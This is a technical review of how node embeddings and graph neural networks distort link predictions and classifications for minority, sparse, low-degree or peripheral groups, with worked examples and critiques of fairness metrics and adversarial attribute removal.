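The first row describes two groups with no contact. In the second, a minority member of a 1,000-person network would have about 95 friends in her own group and 140 in the majority. Anyone studying segregation would want to distinguish these networks, but their vectors have the same inner products. The simple decoder returns the third row, the densest member of the class (μ = 0), for every network in the class.

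A program that reconstructs links from the vectors alone has to pick one network from the class, even if its designer doesn't realise this. Chuang and Chaintreau point out that the average degree would identify the right network, because no two networks in a class have the same average degree. The loss is therefore less serious than it first looks. Whoever trains the embedding knows the average degree, and storing it with the vectors would be enough to recover the true probabilities exactly in the two-community model.

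### When size and density pull in opposite directions

Chuang and Chaintreau calculate η for many combinations of parameters and find that a community's relative excess almost always grows as the community becomes smaller or sparser. The two effects reinforce each other if the smaller community is also the sparser one, and compete if it is denser. Solving the equations for two further cases illustrates this. The third row of the table uses the example network's group shares and link probabilities, in the limit of a very large network.

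| Shares of nodes | True probability within each group | Between groups | Decoded probability within each group | Excess in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.52 and 0.59 | 0.42 and 0.49 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.58 and 0.62 | 0.48 and 0.32 |
| 83% and 17% | 0.09 and 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.51 and 0.67 | 0.42 and 0.41 |

When the groups are equal in size, the sparser one has the larger excess because decoded probabilities within a group cannot go below 0.5, which is further from the sparser group's true probability of 0.1 than from the denser group's 0.3. Vector length does not explain the larger excess, since the sparser group's vectors are shorter. The true probabilities differ by a factor of three but the decoded ones by only 7%, so the embedding hides most of the difference in density.

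In the example network, the effects of size and density almost cancel, and the two excesses differ by only about 0.005. Chuang and Chaintreau report that the sparser community has the larger excess in most of the range they examined, but not when the other community is only slightly denser and is small enough.

Numerical results for three communities follow the same pattern, though without a proof. When the communities are equal in size, have no links between them and have internal link probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their densification rates are 1.18, 1.03 and 0.84. When all three have an internal link probability of 0.2 but hold 20%, 30% and 50% of the nodes, the rates are 1.15, 1.01 and 0.86.

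### A test on Facebook networks

Real networks differ from stochastic block models because people vary in how many friends they have, and friends of friends tend to know each other. To test whether the prediction still holds in real networks, Chuang and Chaintreau used Facebook100, a collection of friendship networks from 100 American universities in September 2005. From each network they kept only the members of the classes of 2005 and 2008, which are usually well separated, and treated the class years as the two communities.

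They embedded each network in six dimensions with uniform vertex sampling, drawing at least 200 nodes at a time. They converted the inner products into link probabilities, averaged these within each class, and subtracted the share of pairs that were friends. The observed densification ratio is this excess for 2008 divided by the excess for 2005. The theory predicts a ratio of 1/η², which depends only on the two classes' relative sizes, the density within each class, and the density between them.

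Chuang and Chaintreau report that the predicted and observed ratios correlate strongly across the universities, though they plot the relationship without giving a coefficient. Smaller and sparser classes consistently had the larger excess, and the imbalance was sometimes greater than in a block model. This is good evidence that the mechanism does not depend on the artificial regularity of block models, but weaker evidence about systems in use, because the test keeps the same sampling and decoder as the theory. Class years are also a convenient choice of community rather than a sensitive group. Because the test compares averages, it does not show whether the embedding ranked anyone's actual friends well.

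### Sparser networks and random walks

An internal link probability of 0.1 is high for a large network. The average VK user has fewer than 300 links, so only about one pair of users in 700,000 is linked. In the theory, the disparity fades as networks get sparser, because all decoded probabilities approach one half. If the two groups in Chuang and Chaintreau's example had an internal probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the decoded values would be about 0.50 and 0.51, and the ratio of the excesses would drop from 1.17 to 1.02. The embedding would also be nearly useless, because all its vectors would be close to zero.

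Methods in practical use avoid this by looking at linked pairs far more often than uniform sampling would. Davison and Austern analyse a simplified version of node2vec with unbiased walks, in which only consecutive nodes count as co-occurring. With long walks, one random node per position in the walk, and those random nodes drawn in proportion to how often walks visit them, the inner product that training aims for in a sparse network is approximately

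$$\log \frac{\text{actual link probability}}{\text{link probability expected from the two nodes' degrees}}$$

This target stays the same if every link probability falls by the same factor, which may help explain why random walks work well on sparse networks.

It still does not remove the restriction on inner products. In the example network, every node links to ten of the 119 others, so the expected probability is 0.084 for every pair. The targets are log(0.091/0.084) = 0.08 within the majority, log(0.263/0.084) = 1.14 within the minority and log(0.050/0.084) = −0.52 between them. The square of −0.52 is 0.27, which exceeds 0.08 × 1.14 = 0.09, so no vectors can meet all three targets. Some distortion is unavoidable if each node has a single vector. The distortion need not favour the same group, and Chuang and Chaintreau leave the extension to random walks for future work.

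### Ranking, offsets and second vectors

The decoder matters at least as much as the sampling. A friend recommender only has to rank candidates for each user, so it does not need link probabilities. In the 70/30 example, members of either group score higher with their own community than with the other, so both get lists of the right people and the disparity disappears. But a program that ranks all pairs in the network together would put every minority pair ahead of every majority pair, even though links are equally common in the two groups.

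Another simple change is to add a constant to every inner product before converting it into a probability. If the constant is the log-odds of q, which is −2.94 in the example network, the inner products only need to be 0.64 within the majority, 1.91 within the minority and zero between them. These values satisfy all three conditions, so the decoder would return 0.091, 0.263 and 0.050 exactly. The same calculation works whenever q is above zero and both communities' internal link probabilities are at least q. For homophilic groups, then, the disparity comes from using inner products without an offset, not from embeddings in general.

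Davison and Austern propose a more general remedy, a Krein inner product, which subtracts the products of some coordinates instead of adding them. Two members of the same group can then have a negative score, which removes the difficulty even for groups that mainly link to each other. They tested it on the 10,312 bloggers whose interests Perozzi and colleagues had predicted with DeepWalk. With random-walk sampling, accuracy rose from 0.154 to 0.250 on a measure that weights every interest equally, and from 0.203 to 0.245 on a protein network. Rare categories may well have gained, since they count as much as common ones, but the averages don't show which categories improved.

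A third way to avoid this restriction is to give each node two vectors and score a pair by the inner product of one node's first vector with the other's second. The average score within a group can then be negative, because it is no longer a squared length. VK's recommender has two vectors per user, so the restriction does not apply to it. Grover and Leskovec write node2vec's objective with one vector per node, but Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2020) note in *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks* that DeepWalk and node2vec both produce two. Whether the theory covers a system may therefore depend on which vectors its engineers keep.

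### Too few dimensions for many small communities

The number of dimensions plays no part in the two-community theory, but it matters when a network has many small communities. *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks* (Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues, 2020) studies triangles, which are groups of three people who all know each other. In a community of 20 people who are all friends, each person has 19 links, but there are 1,140 triangles, or 57 per person. A random community of 100 people with nine internal links each has about 1.2 triangles per person. Small, close-knit communities therefore have many more triangles per person to lose.

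Seshadhri and colleagues use a decoder that takes the inner product itself as the link probability, setting negative values to zero and values above one to one. They prove that if a network of n nodes has at least Δ triangles per node among nodes with at most c expected links, the number of dimensions must grow almost in proportion to n, as n/log² n.

The core of the proof is short if all vectors have the same length L. No pair can then have a link probability above L². A triangle consists of two links from one person and a third link between the two friends, so the expected number of triangles is at most L²c²n. For this to reach Δn, L must be at least √Δ/c, so the vectors cannot be very short. But each person has few links, so almost all pairs must have an inner product near or below zero. A space with few dimensions can hold only a limited number of long vectors that are nearly perpendicular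 or point away from each other.

Seshadhri and colleagues also embedded a network of physics co-authors in 100 dimensions and generated new networks from the vectors. The new networks had about the right total number of triangles but 100 to 1,000 times too few among authors with few links, a shortfall that the total alone would not have revealed. Vectors from node2vec failed in the same way with every decoder the researchers tried.

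Chanpuriya and colleagues object that the theorem, like the two-community result, depends on having one vector per node. Their counterexample places people on a line, with each community in a tight cluster and the clusters more than two units apart. They score a pair as 2 minus the squared distance, which is above one within a cluster and below zero between clusters, so the decoder returns every community exactly. With two vectors per person, this takes three dimensions, however many communities there are. They also found 128-dimensional vectors that reproduce every link among the 10,312 bloggers.

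The objection is mathematically correct but offers limited reassurance, because ordinary training may not find suitable vectors even if they exist. In Seshadhri and colleagues' tests, the node2vec vectors failed to reproduce the triangles. Chanpuriya and colleagues also warn that vectors that reproduce every link may simply be overfitting. For a minority made up of many small communities, such as the structural minorities of Potka and colleagues, the risk is that an embedding with too few dimensions won't preserve the tight clusters around its members. The two-community theory, by contrast, predicts too many links within such groups.

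### Whether extra predicted links help a minority

The theory predicts that densification will usually make a small or sparse group's links score too high. The language-school user had the opposite problem, because her group's links scored too low and her friends fell below the cut-off. Chuang and Chaintreau note that researchers disagree about what link prediction should do for small or sparse groups. Some want it to strengthen these communities, others want equal link probabilities regardless of group, and others want more links between groups. The minority's larger excess is a benefit under the first aim and an error under the second. The third aim concerns the excess between the groups, which raised the link probability from zero to 0.46 in the 70/30 example.

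The harm from predicting too many links also depends on how the scores are used. A member of a sparse minority can ignore bad friend suggestions, but if the same scores help detect bad actors, as at Snap, the extra predicted links could connect her to suspects she has never met.

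## How neighbour averaging produces gaps between groups

The distortion that Chuang and Chaintreau describe arises when a program compares two finished vectors. A graph neural network can disadvantage a minority earlier, while computing the vectors, because each layer averages a node's features with those of its neighbours.

Suppose every majority node in the example network has the feature +1 and every minority node has −1, which could represent the two languages people speak. If a layer averages over the neighbours only, a majority node gets (9 × 1 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and a minority node gets (5 × 1 − 5)/10 = 0. The majority's value moves by 0.2 and the minority's by 1. The same 100 links between the groups cause both changes, but the minority's value moves more because these links make up half of its links and only a tenth of the majority's.

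A second layer averages the new values. A majority node gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, and a minority node gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. The minority node's value is now closer to the majority's original +1 than to its own original −1. The right half of the table repeats the calculation with each node's own value included as an eleventh value in the average.

| Layers | Majority | Minority | Gap | Majority, own value included | Minority, own value included | Gap |
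|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

If a node's own value is left out of the average, each layer multiplies the gap between the groups by 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, which is also the network's assortativity coefficient. All values approach 0.67, the average over the whole network, which the majority largely determines. Including the node's own value raises the factor only to 0.45, because it is just one of the eleven values averaged. GraphSAGE makes much more difference by keeping the node's own value separate from the neighbour average. A majority node then has the pair (1, 0.8) and a minority node has (−1, 0), so training can still use the original feature.

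### Smaller gaps and less noise

According to much of the fairness literature, averaging makes groups more distinct. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, argues that repeated averaging can strengthen the correlation between links and a sensitive attribute, so that vectors encode group membership even if the attribute is not a feature. This seems to contradict the table, where the gap shrinks with every layer.

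Averaging neighbours' features can move two groups closer together and still make them easier to tell apart, because real features are noisy and averaging reduces the noise as well as the gap. Suppose each node's feature is +1 or −1, depending on its group, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. The average of ten such errors has a standard deviation of 0.32σ. The gap between the groups is 2/σ times the noise before averaging and about 2.5/σ times the noise afterwards.

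*FMP* (2022) derives a condition of this kind. Averaging increases group bias if the square of the factor that multiplies the gap, times the factor by which the variance falls, is greater than one. In the example network, this product is 0.4² × 10 = 1.6. With the same mixture of neighbours but only six links per node, it would be 0.96, and averaging would blur the groups slightly. A second layer doesn't help either. The gap falls to 0.32, while the noise cannot fall below 0.13σ, partly because a tenth of all two-step walks return to their starting node.

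One layer of averaging can thus reveal who belongs to the minority and also pull its members' values away from their real characteristics. The first effect matters when a hiring tool should ignore ethnicity, and the second matters when recommendations should reflect a user's own language.

In *FairGAT*, Kose and Shen (2023) derive an upper bound on the gap between group averages in layers that use attention. They assume that every node has at least one neighbour in the other group and that all nodes give such neighbours the same total weight, α. The bound contains the factor |2α − 1|, and its other terms depend on the weight matrix and on the spread within each group. The factor is zero at α = 0.5, but in the example network both groups would then average exactly zero, so the layer would erase the feature for everyone. With plain averaging in that network, α is 0.1 for the majority and 0.5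 for the minority, which is why the minority loses more.

### Local homophily

So far, the feature has identified the group. A classifier usually predicts something else, such as occupation, and then it matters whether a node's neighbours share its label. *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) stresses that homophily by label and homophily by sensitive attribute are different quantities. For example, a minority member may have half her friends in the majority but share an occupation with all of her friends.

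*Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (Loveland and Koutra, 2024) defines a node's local homophily as the share of its neighbours that have its label. A GNN trained on nodes with high local homophily learns to treat the neighbours' features as evidence about the node itself. This can lead it to predict the wrong label for a node whose neighbours mostly have other labels. If the label in the example network were group membership, local homophily would be 0.9 for every majority node and 0.5 for every minority node, compared with 0.83 for the network as a whole.

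Loveland and Koutra's theory considers two test nodes that have the same true label but belong to different sensitive groups. In the training data, label and group always coincide, so the model partly relies on the group. Both test nodes have d neighbours and a local homophily of h + α, where h is the ratio for the whole network. According to their formula, the gap between the two nodes' scores for the correct label changes with α as follows:

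$$\frac{\text{gap}(\alpha)}{\text{gap}(0)} = 1 + \frac{2d\alpha}{1 + d(2h-1)}$$

In the formula, the gap is already positive at α = 0, because the training data tied label to group. With d = 10 and h = 0.83, the gap for a node with a local homophily of 0.5 is only 13% as large, and below 0.45 the gap changes sign. This contradicts the paper's text, which suggests that a gap appears only when α differs from zero and grows with the distance from zero. The evidence for an effect of unusual local homophily therefore comes from the experiments.

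These use three networks, each with a label to predict and a sensitive attribute:

| Network | People | Label | Sensitive attribute | Homophily by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers, a crowdsourcing platform | 11,758 | Banned or not | English or another language | 0.58 |
| Students on Facebook | 7,016 | Five majors | Gender | 0.39 |
| Pokec, a social network | 69,949 | Five occupations | Gender | 0.38 |

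Loveland and Koutra trained seven GNNs on each network, including four designed for fairness. They tested each model once on typical nodes and once on nodes whose local homophily was rare in the training data. They measured the statistical parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of receiving a given prediction, and subtracted the gap of a model that ignores the links from each result.

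On this measure, the gap averaged 8.6 percentage points higher for the unusual nodes on Tolokers and 13.6 points higher on Pokec, but 3.4 points lower on Facebook. The networks rank in the same order by how far the test nodes' local homophily was from that of the training nodes (0.082 on Tolokers, 0.179 on Pokec and 0.037 on Facebook, using a standard distance metric). Loveland and Koutra call the relationship nearly linear, but three networks are too few to establish that.

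The subtraction also makes the increase on Pokec easy to misread. Six of the seven GNNs had a smaller gap than the link-free model in both tests. The plain graph convolutional network's gap, for example, was 34 points smaller on typical nodes and 22 points smaller on unusual ones. The increase means that the GNNs' advantage shrank, and part of that change could come from the link-free model.

Loveland and Koutra also rewired a limited number of links in each network to make it strongly homophilous or strongly heterophilous (where most links join nodes with different labels). Nodes with unusual local homophily then had a gap 8.8 points higher in the homophilous versions and 5.4 points lower in the heterophilous ones. This is better evidence that links matter, because the people and their features stayed the same. It also suggests that people are most at risk when they differ from their neighbours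 in a network where most people don't.

Among the unmodified networks, LINKX, which processes links and features separately before combining them, had the most stable gap between groups. Its gap fell by 1 point on Tolokers and rose by 6 on Pokec. But its accuracy on Tolokers was 20 points lower than the link-free model's.

Loveland and Koutra built new datasets because they found the usual ones unsuitable. Three popular benchmarks, German, Recidivism and Credit, link people with similar features rather than people with social ties, which makes nearly every neighbourhood homophilous. An earlier version of Pokec provides labels and sensitive attributes for only about 1% of its nodes. The Facebook networks exist in several versions, and their usual task is to predict gender, which leaves no obvious sensitive attribute. Other benchmarks use a structural property of web pages as the "sensitive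 attribute", so a fairness score on them doesn't measure how a model treats a social group.

### Few links and marginal positions

Low-degree nodes can do worse even if their neighbours are just as similar to them. Suppose all of a node's neighbours share its label and have a feature of 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and a classifier checks whether the neighbours' average is above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the results are:

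| Neighbours | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of an error | Upper bound on that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2% | 20% |

The last column applies a theorem from *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (Subramonian, Kang and Sun, 2024). Under this theorem, the chance of preferring a given wrong label is at most 1/(1 + R), where R is the square of the average margin in favour of the correct label, divided by the margin's variance. The paper also shows that in a simplified GNN, low-degree and high-degree nodes with similarly homophilous neighbourhoods have similar average vectors, but the low-degree nodes' vectors vary more. The theorem gives only an upper limit on errors, so it does not by itself prove that low-degree nodes are misclassified more often.

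In an earlier experiment, reported in *CAFIN*, Arun, Aanegola and colleagues (2023) trained GraphSAGE on a network of 7,126 users of the streaming site Twitch and found that accuracy rose by 0.51 percentage points with each additional link. Adding a term to the training loss that weighs more heavily for nodes with few links reduced this increase to 0.41 points. Across six networks, the added term reduced the disparity in node classification between nodes above and below the median degree by 18% to 80%, but the effect on overall accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 7.7.

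Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Nodes Matter*, looked at position instead of degree. They measured closeness centrality, which is high for nodes that can reach all others by short paths. In six networks of papers, authors and products, its correlation with a graph convolutional network's accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Even the highest value is modest and corresponds to about 14% of the variance. To isolate the effect of structure, they also replaced the nodes' real features with random vectors that training could adjust. With real features, a marginal user's own profile might make up for much of what her neighbours don't provide.

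Researchers disagreed about why these differences arise. Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 38 papers and found that the explanations were often poorly tested and sometimes incompatible. According to some papers, the vectors of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly; according to others, they vary more. Both can occur, depending on how a layer weights neighbours. Low-degree nodes have noisier vectors under plain averaging. Under Kipf and Welling's weighting, the size of a vector grows roughly with the square root of the node's degree, so the vectors of low-degree nodes vary less but also lie closer to the boundary between labels. Relative to the noise, their distance from that boundary is about as poor under either weighting.

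Kipf and Welling's weighting also limits how much one training step can change a node's loss, and this limit is proportional to the square root of the node's degree. A model whose training stops early may therefore fit low-degree nodes less well than high-degree ones. With enough training, the models in Subramonian and colleagues' experiments nearly reached the maximum possible accuracy on the training nodes.

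Subramonian and colleagues tested eight real networks and found no clear advantage for high-degree nodes in the two heterophilous ones. More neighbours help only if they tend to indicate the right label. Including a node in its own average widened the gap in neighbourhood diversity between low-degree and high-degree nodes, while carrying a node's features forward separately narrowed it.

Later work has mostly focused on remedies. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) draws on Subramonian and colleagues' account and uses labels to give low-degree nodes more examples to learn from. Hoang, Jeon and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation*, add links between low-degree nodes that are a few steps apart and have similar features. They measured the average difference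 in true positive rates between the fifth of nodes with the most links and the fifth with the fewest. On the citation network Cora, the difference was 4.3 points, compared with 12.5 for a standard attention-based GNN. On CiteSeer, another citation network, it was still 11.8, and on two networks of Amazon products other methods did better.

Hoang and colleagues also report how much the distribution of predicted labels differs between the two fifths, but this is a poor measure of degree bias. Subramonian and colleagues observe that low-degree papers in CiteSeer are concentrated in a few subjects. Even a perfect classifier would therefore predict a different mix of subjects for each group and appear biased.

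### Distance from the training nodes

The people whose labels a model learns from can also be unrepresentative. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, analyse GNNs that first average features over the network and then classify the result. They define the distance of a group V from the set of training nodes T as

$$\epsilon = \max_{j \in V}\; \min_{i \in T}\; \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

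where g is a node's averaged feature vector. In words, find the nearest training node for each member of the group, and take the largest of those distances. Under several assumptions, chiefly that nodes with similar averaged features have similar chances of each label, the group's expected error is at most the training error plus terms that mostly grow with ε. A single remote member can make ε large for the whole group, so the bound may be far too pessimistic for everyone else.

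To test the prediction, Ma and colleagues trained four GNNs on 20 nodes per label, sorted 1,000 test nodes by each node's distance from the nearest training node, and divided them into five equal groups. Over 40 random trials on each of three citation networks, accuracy fell as distance increased in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and network. The pattern was similar when they measured distance by the number of links on the shortest path to a training node, a measure that is easier to calculate and explain.

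A model that ignored the links also did worse on distant nodes. Ma and colleagues suspected this was because papers close together in the network have similar features anyway. When they added independent noise to the features, the pattern persisted for the GNNs but disappeared for the link-free model on two of the networks and weakened on the third. This supports their explanation and indicates that averaging makes accuracy on a node depend on where the training nodes are.

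In another experiment, every label had 20 training nodes, but one label's nodes came mainly from central positions and the other labels' nodes mainly from peripheral ones. The GNNs then wrongly assigned the label with central training nodes far more often than the link-free model did. Giving each group the same number of examples is therefore not enough if one group's examples are much better connected.

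Choosing training nodes at random can also leave out a small group. If 12 of the 120 nodes in the example network are chosen this way, there is a 10% chance that none belongs to the minority. After one layer, every minority node would then be 0.8 away from the nearest training node, while every majority node would be at distance zero. Even when the training set includes minority nodes, they carry less weight. For a model of imbalanced labels, *GraphSB* (2025) calculates that if one label is β times as common as another, the rarer label's expected influence on training is proportional to 1/β. If the labels in the example network matched the groups, β would be 5.

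Ma and colleagues grouped nodes by degree, closeness or two other measures of centrality and found no clear trend in accuracy, except for particular combinations of model and network. This fits poorly with other research on degree, perhaps partly because most papers in these networks have few links, so five equal groups hardly isolate the well-connected ones. Having many links also makes a node more likely to have a neighbour in the training set, so degree may partly be a proxy for distance from the training nodes. Distance cannot fully explain the effect of degree, however, because Han and colleagues still found a correlation with centrality when they used 90% of nodes for training, which leaves few nodes far from a labelled one. On the present evidence, degree bias is common but not universal, and distance from the training nodes is the better predictor when labels are scarce.

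### Comparing similar members of each group

A gap between sensitive groups may be nothing more than a difference in degree, local homophily or distance from the training nodes. Suppose a model is 86% accurate for a majority of 1,000 people and 76% accurate for a minority of 200:

| Group | Few links | Many links | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 200 people, 70% | 800 people, 90% | 86% |
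| Minority | 140 people, 70% | 60 people, 90% | 76% |

Among people with similar numbers of links, accuracy is the same for both groups, so the ten-point gap reflects only the minority's lower degrees. If the minority's accuracy were instead 60% and 80% in the two columns, the overall gap would be 20 points, and the minority's lower degrees would account for half of it.

The same comparison works for local homophily and for distance from the training nodes, and ideally for all three factors at once, but each category must contain members of both groups. In the example network with group membership as the label, no majority node has the same local homophily as a minority node, so the groups cannot be compared this way. One can then rewire some links, as Loveland and Koutra did, and see whether the gap changes while people and features stay fixed. One can also train a model on the same features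 without links, because any gap already present there did not come from averaging.

The experiments on degree, position and distance could not answer the question for sensitive groups, because they divided nodes by their place in the network and mostly used networks of papers and products. Loveland and Koutra compared genders and language groups but did not match them on degree or distance from the training nodes.

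Even a complete match would identify the cause of a gap without excusing it. If minority members have few links because others exclude them, the model in the table still performs ten points worse for the minority, and adjusting for degree hides how exclusion harms them. *k-hop Fairness* (2026), which deals with link prediction, proposes examining how local connectivity differs between sensitive groups, and so treats the difference as part of the problem. The adjusted comparison is most useful for choosing a remedy. Labelling more minority members could reduce their distance from the training nodes, but it would do little for someone whose average is noisy because they have only one neighbour.

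## Measuring disparity in the embeddings themselves

An accuracy gap depends on the task and classifier. Because the same vectors may later be used for friend recommendation, job advertising or fraud detection, researchers also compare the groups' vectors directly. They usually measure either the distance between the groups' distributions or how well a separate model can predict a node's sensitive group from its vector. Under both measures, any difference between the groups counts as bias.

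### The distance between two groups

The usual distance is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that one group's values must move to reproduce the other group's distribution:

$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,|x - y|$$

Here γ ranges over all ways of matching values from distribution P with values from distribution Q. When each node has a single number, sorting both groups and matching them in order minimizes the average distance. Suppose four majority nodes have the values 1, 2, 2 and 3, and two minority nodes have 0 and 4. Each minority node is half of its group, so it matches half of the majority nodes: 0 goes with 1 and 2, and 4 goes with 2 and 3. The distances are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so W is their average, 1.5. Comparing the group averages would miss this difference, because both are 2.

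*EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calculates the Wasserstein distance (W) between the groups for each feature and averages the results, first on the original features and then after spreading them along the links as a GNN does. In one simulation, 500 men and 500 women had features from the same distribution, but the men with the highest values formed one tight community and the women with the lowest values formed another. Spreading the features along these links made the two groups' distributions diverge.

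Their method then edits the features and links to reduce both distances. On six real networks, the edits reduced the distances and the statistical parity gap of GNNs trained on the edited data. But the sizes of the two reductions were barely related. On one Pokec network, the distance after spreading fell by 10% and a graph convolutional network's parity gap fell by about half. On a network of credit card users, the distance fell by 47% and the gap by 29%.

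W has the weakness of depending on the scale of the vectors. In the example network with features of +1 and −1 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2, one layer of neighbour averaging reduces W from 2 to 0.8. But the noise shrinks even more than the gap between the groups, so the best classifier's balanced accuracy in telling them apart rises from 69% to 74%. Dividing W by the spread within the groups after each layer would avoid this contradiction.

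Measuring one dimension at a time can also hide a difference. Suppose half of the majority's vectors are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1), while half of the minority's are (1, −1) and half are (−1, 1). In each dimension, both groups are evenly split between 1 and −1, so W is zero. Yet multiplying a node's two numbers gives 1 for every majority node and −1 for every minority node. Comparing whole vectors reveals the difference, giving a distance of 2, but this distance is harder to estimate reliably when there are many dimensions.

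### Predicting the group from the vector

To measure attribute predictability, an analyst freezes the vectors, trains a new classifier on some nodes and tests it on the rest. *DeBayes* (Buyl and De Bie, 2020) and *FairDrop* (2021) call the result representation bias.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this test when one group is much larger than the other. In the example network, a classifier that labels every node "majority" is right for 100 of the 120 nodes. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing accuracy separately for each group and averaging the results.

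| Classifier | Majority correct | Minority correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "majority" | 100 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 83% | 50% |
| Uses the vectors | 70 of 100 | 16 of 20 | 72% | 75% |

The same thing happens in real data. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz et al., 2022) studied a film recommender with 4,331 male and 1,709 female users. A classifier predicted gender from the recommender's vectors with 69% accuracy, less than the 72% it would have scored by always answering "male". Its balanced accuracy was 71%, so the vectors did reveal gender.

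Guessing among k groups gives a balanced accuracy of 1/k, which *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) uses as its target for full removal of protected attributes. A common alternative is the AUC, the probability that a random minority node gets a higher "minority" score than a random majority node. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 regardless of group sizes.

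With three or more groups, the AUC must be averaged across groups, and the result depends on the weights. Buyl and De Bie's text describes weights proportional to group size, although their printed formula divides by it. Suppose the groups hold 80%, 15% and 5% of the nodes, and the vectors identify the smallest group perfectly but don't distinguish the other two. Weighting by size gives an average of 0.63, and weighting the groups equally gives 0.72. Equal weights seem better for a study of minorities.

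### A user who asks the system to ignore her gender

Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, argue for making attributes unpredictable. They imagine a user who presses a button to make a film recommender ignore her gender. They argue that she expects her recommendations not to depend on her gender in any way, which they express as statistical independence between her gender and every film's score.

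Enforcing independence separately for millions of possible recommendations would be impractical. But if a score depends on the user only through her vector, making the vector independent of gender is enough. Independence means that the mutual information between the vector and gender, which measures how much the vector reduces uncertainty about gender, is zero. Bose and Hamilton call this representational invariance, and it also implies equal average scores for men and women.

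They try to achieve it through adversarial training. A filter f transforms the user's vector z, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to predict her gender a from the result. For one attribute, the loss is

$$L = L_{link} + \lambda \log D(f(z), a)$$

where L_link is the usual link prediction loss, D is the probability that the discriminator gives to the user's actual gender, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The filter is trained to lower L and the discriminator to raise it. If D falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the logarithm falls from −0.11 to −0.69, so the filter gains by confusing the discriminator. It cannot gain for long by making the discriminator consistently wrong, because the discriminator would learn to reverse its answers. Each attribute has its own filter, and a user who wants several attributes ignored gets the average of the filters' outputs.

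Bose and Hamilton prove that the mutual information goes to zero as λ grows without limit, provided both networks are flexible enough and the discriminator always reaches its best response. They note that a filter giving every user the same vector would satisfy the theorem.

On MovieLens, a dataset of a million film ratings by 6,040 users, the AUC for predicting gender fell from 0.712 to 0.511 when the system hid gender, age and occupation together. The typical error in predicted ratings rose 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01 stars. Accuracy in predicting age fell from 0.412 to 0.313, below the 0.367 from always choosing the most common age group, but this low accuracy does not show that all information about age was removed.

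Results were worse on Freebase, a database of facts about entities such as people and films. The "sensitive" attributes there were types of entity, such as award nominees. The AUCs fell only from 0.97–0.99 to 0.77–0.81, while the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. Bose and Hamilton point out that an entity's type is probably very relevant to which links it has.

The step I'd expect critics to press is the first one, which Bose and Hamilton regard as uncontroversial.

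A user who presses the button may only want the recommendations that a man with her viewing history would get. But if women watch more romances on average, statistical independence from gender also requires the system to discard part of what her history shows about how much she likes romances.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, object that a user's gender can leak through the vectors of neighbouring nodes. In a GNN recommender trained on MovieLens, a user's own vector predicted gender with an AUC of 0.70, and the average vector of the films the user had rated predicted it with an AUC of 0.68. This leak matters for privacy and for any later model that averages over neighbours again, but it doesn't refute Bose and Hamilton's argument about scores, which only requires the user's own vector to be independent of gender.

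### Attributes that remain recoverable

A discriminator's failure during training is weak evidence that a representation no longer encodes an attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a model to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writers' race, which they inferred partly from dialect. The discriminator ended at 49% accuracy, no better than guessing (50%), but a new classifier with the same design, trained on the same data, reached 56%. The model had probably learned to defeat only the discriminator it was trained against, leaving other traces of race that a new classifier could find.

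Ganhör and colleagues found the same pattern in their film recommender, where adversarial training reduced a new classifier's balanced accuracy from 0.707 to 0.572, still above the chance level of 0.5. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes the same pattern outside graph data. Bose and Hamilton did test with new classifiers, so their MovieLens result does not have this flaw. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got AUCs for gender of 0.52 and 0.54, but they used a linear classifier, which can miss a good deal of the information about gender.

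*MONET* (Palowitch and Perozzi, 2019) removes all linear correlation between the vectors and an attribute. On a network of 1,107 political blogs, half liberal and half conservative, a linear classifier then predicted affiliation no better than it did from random vectors. A non-linear classifier could still recover affiliation, and did so even more accurately from vectors produced by adversarial training. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) equates zero correlation with independence, but the *MONET* result and the earlier example with vectors such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) contradict this. A high predictability score proves that the information is present, but a low score proves only that one classifier failed to find it.

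### Noise and borrowed vectors

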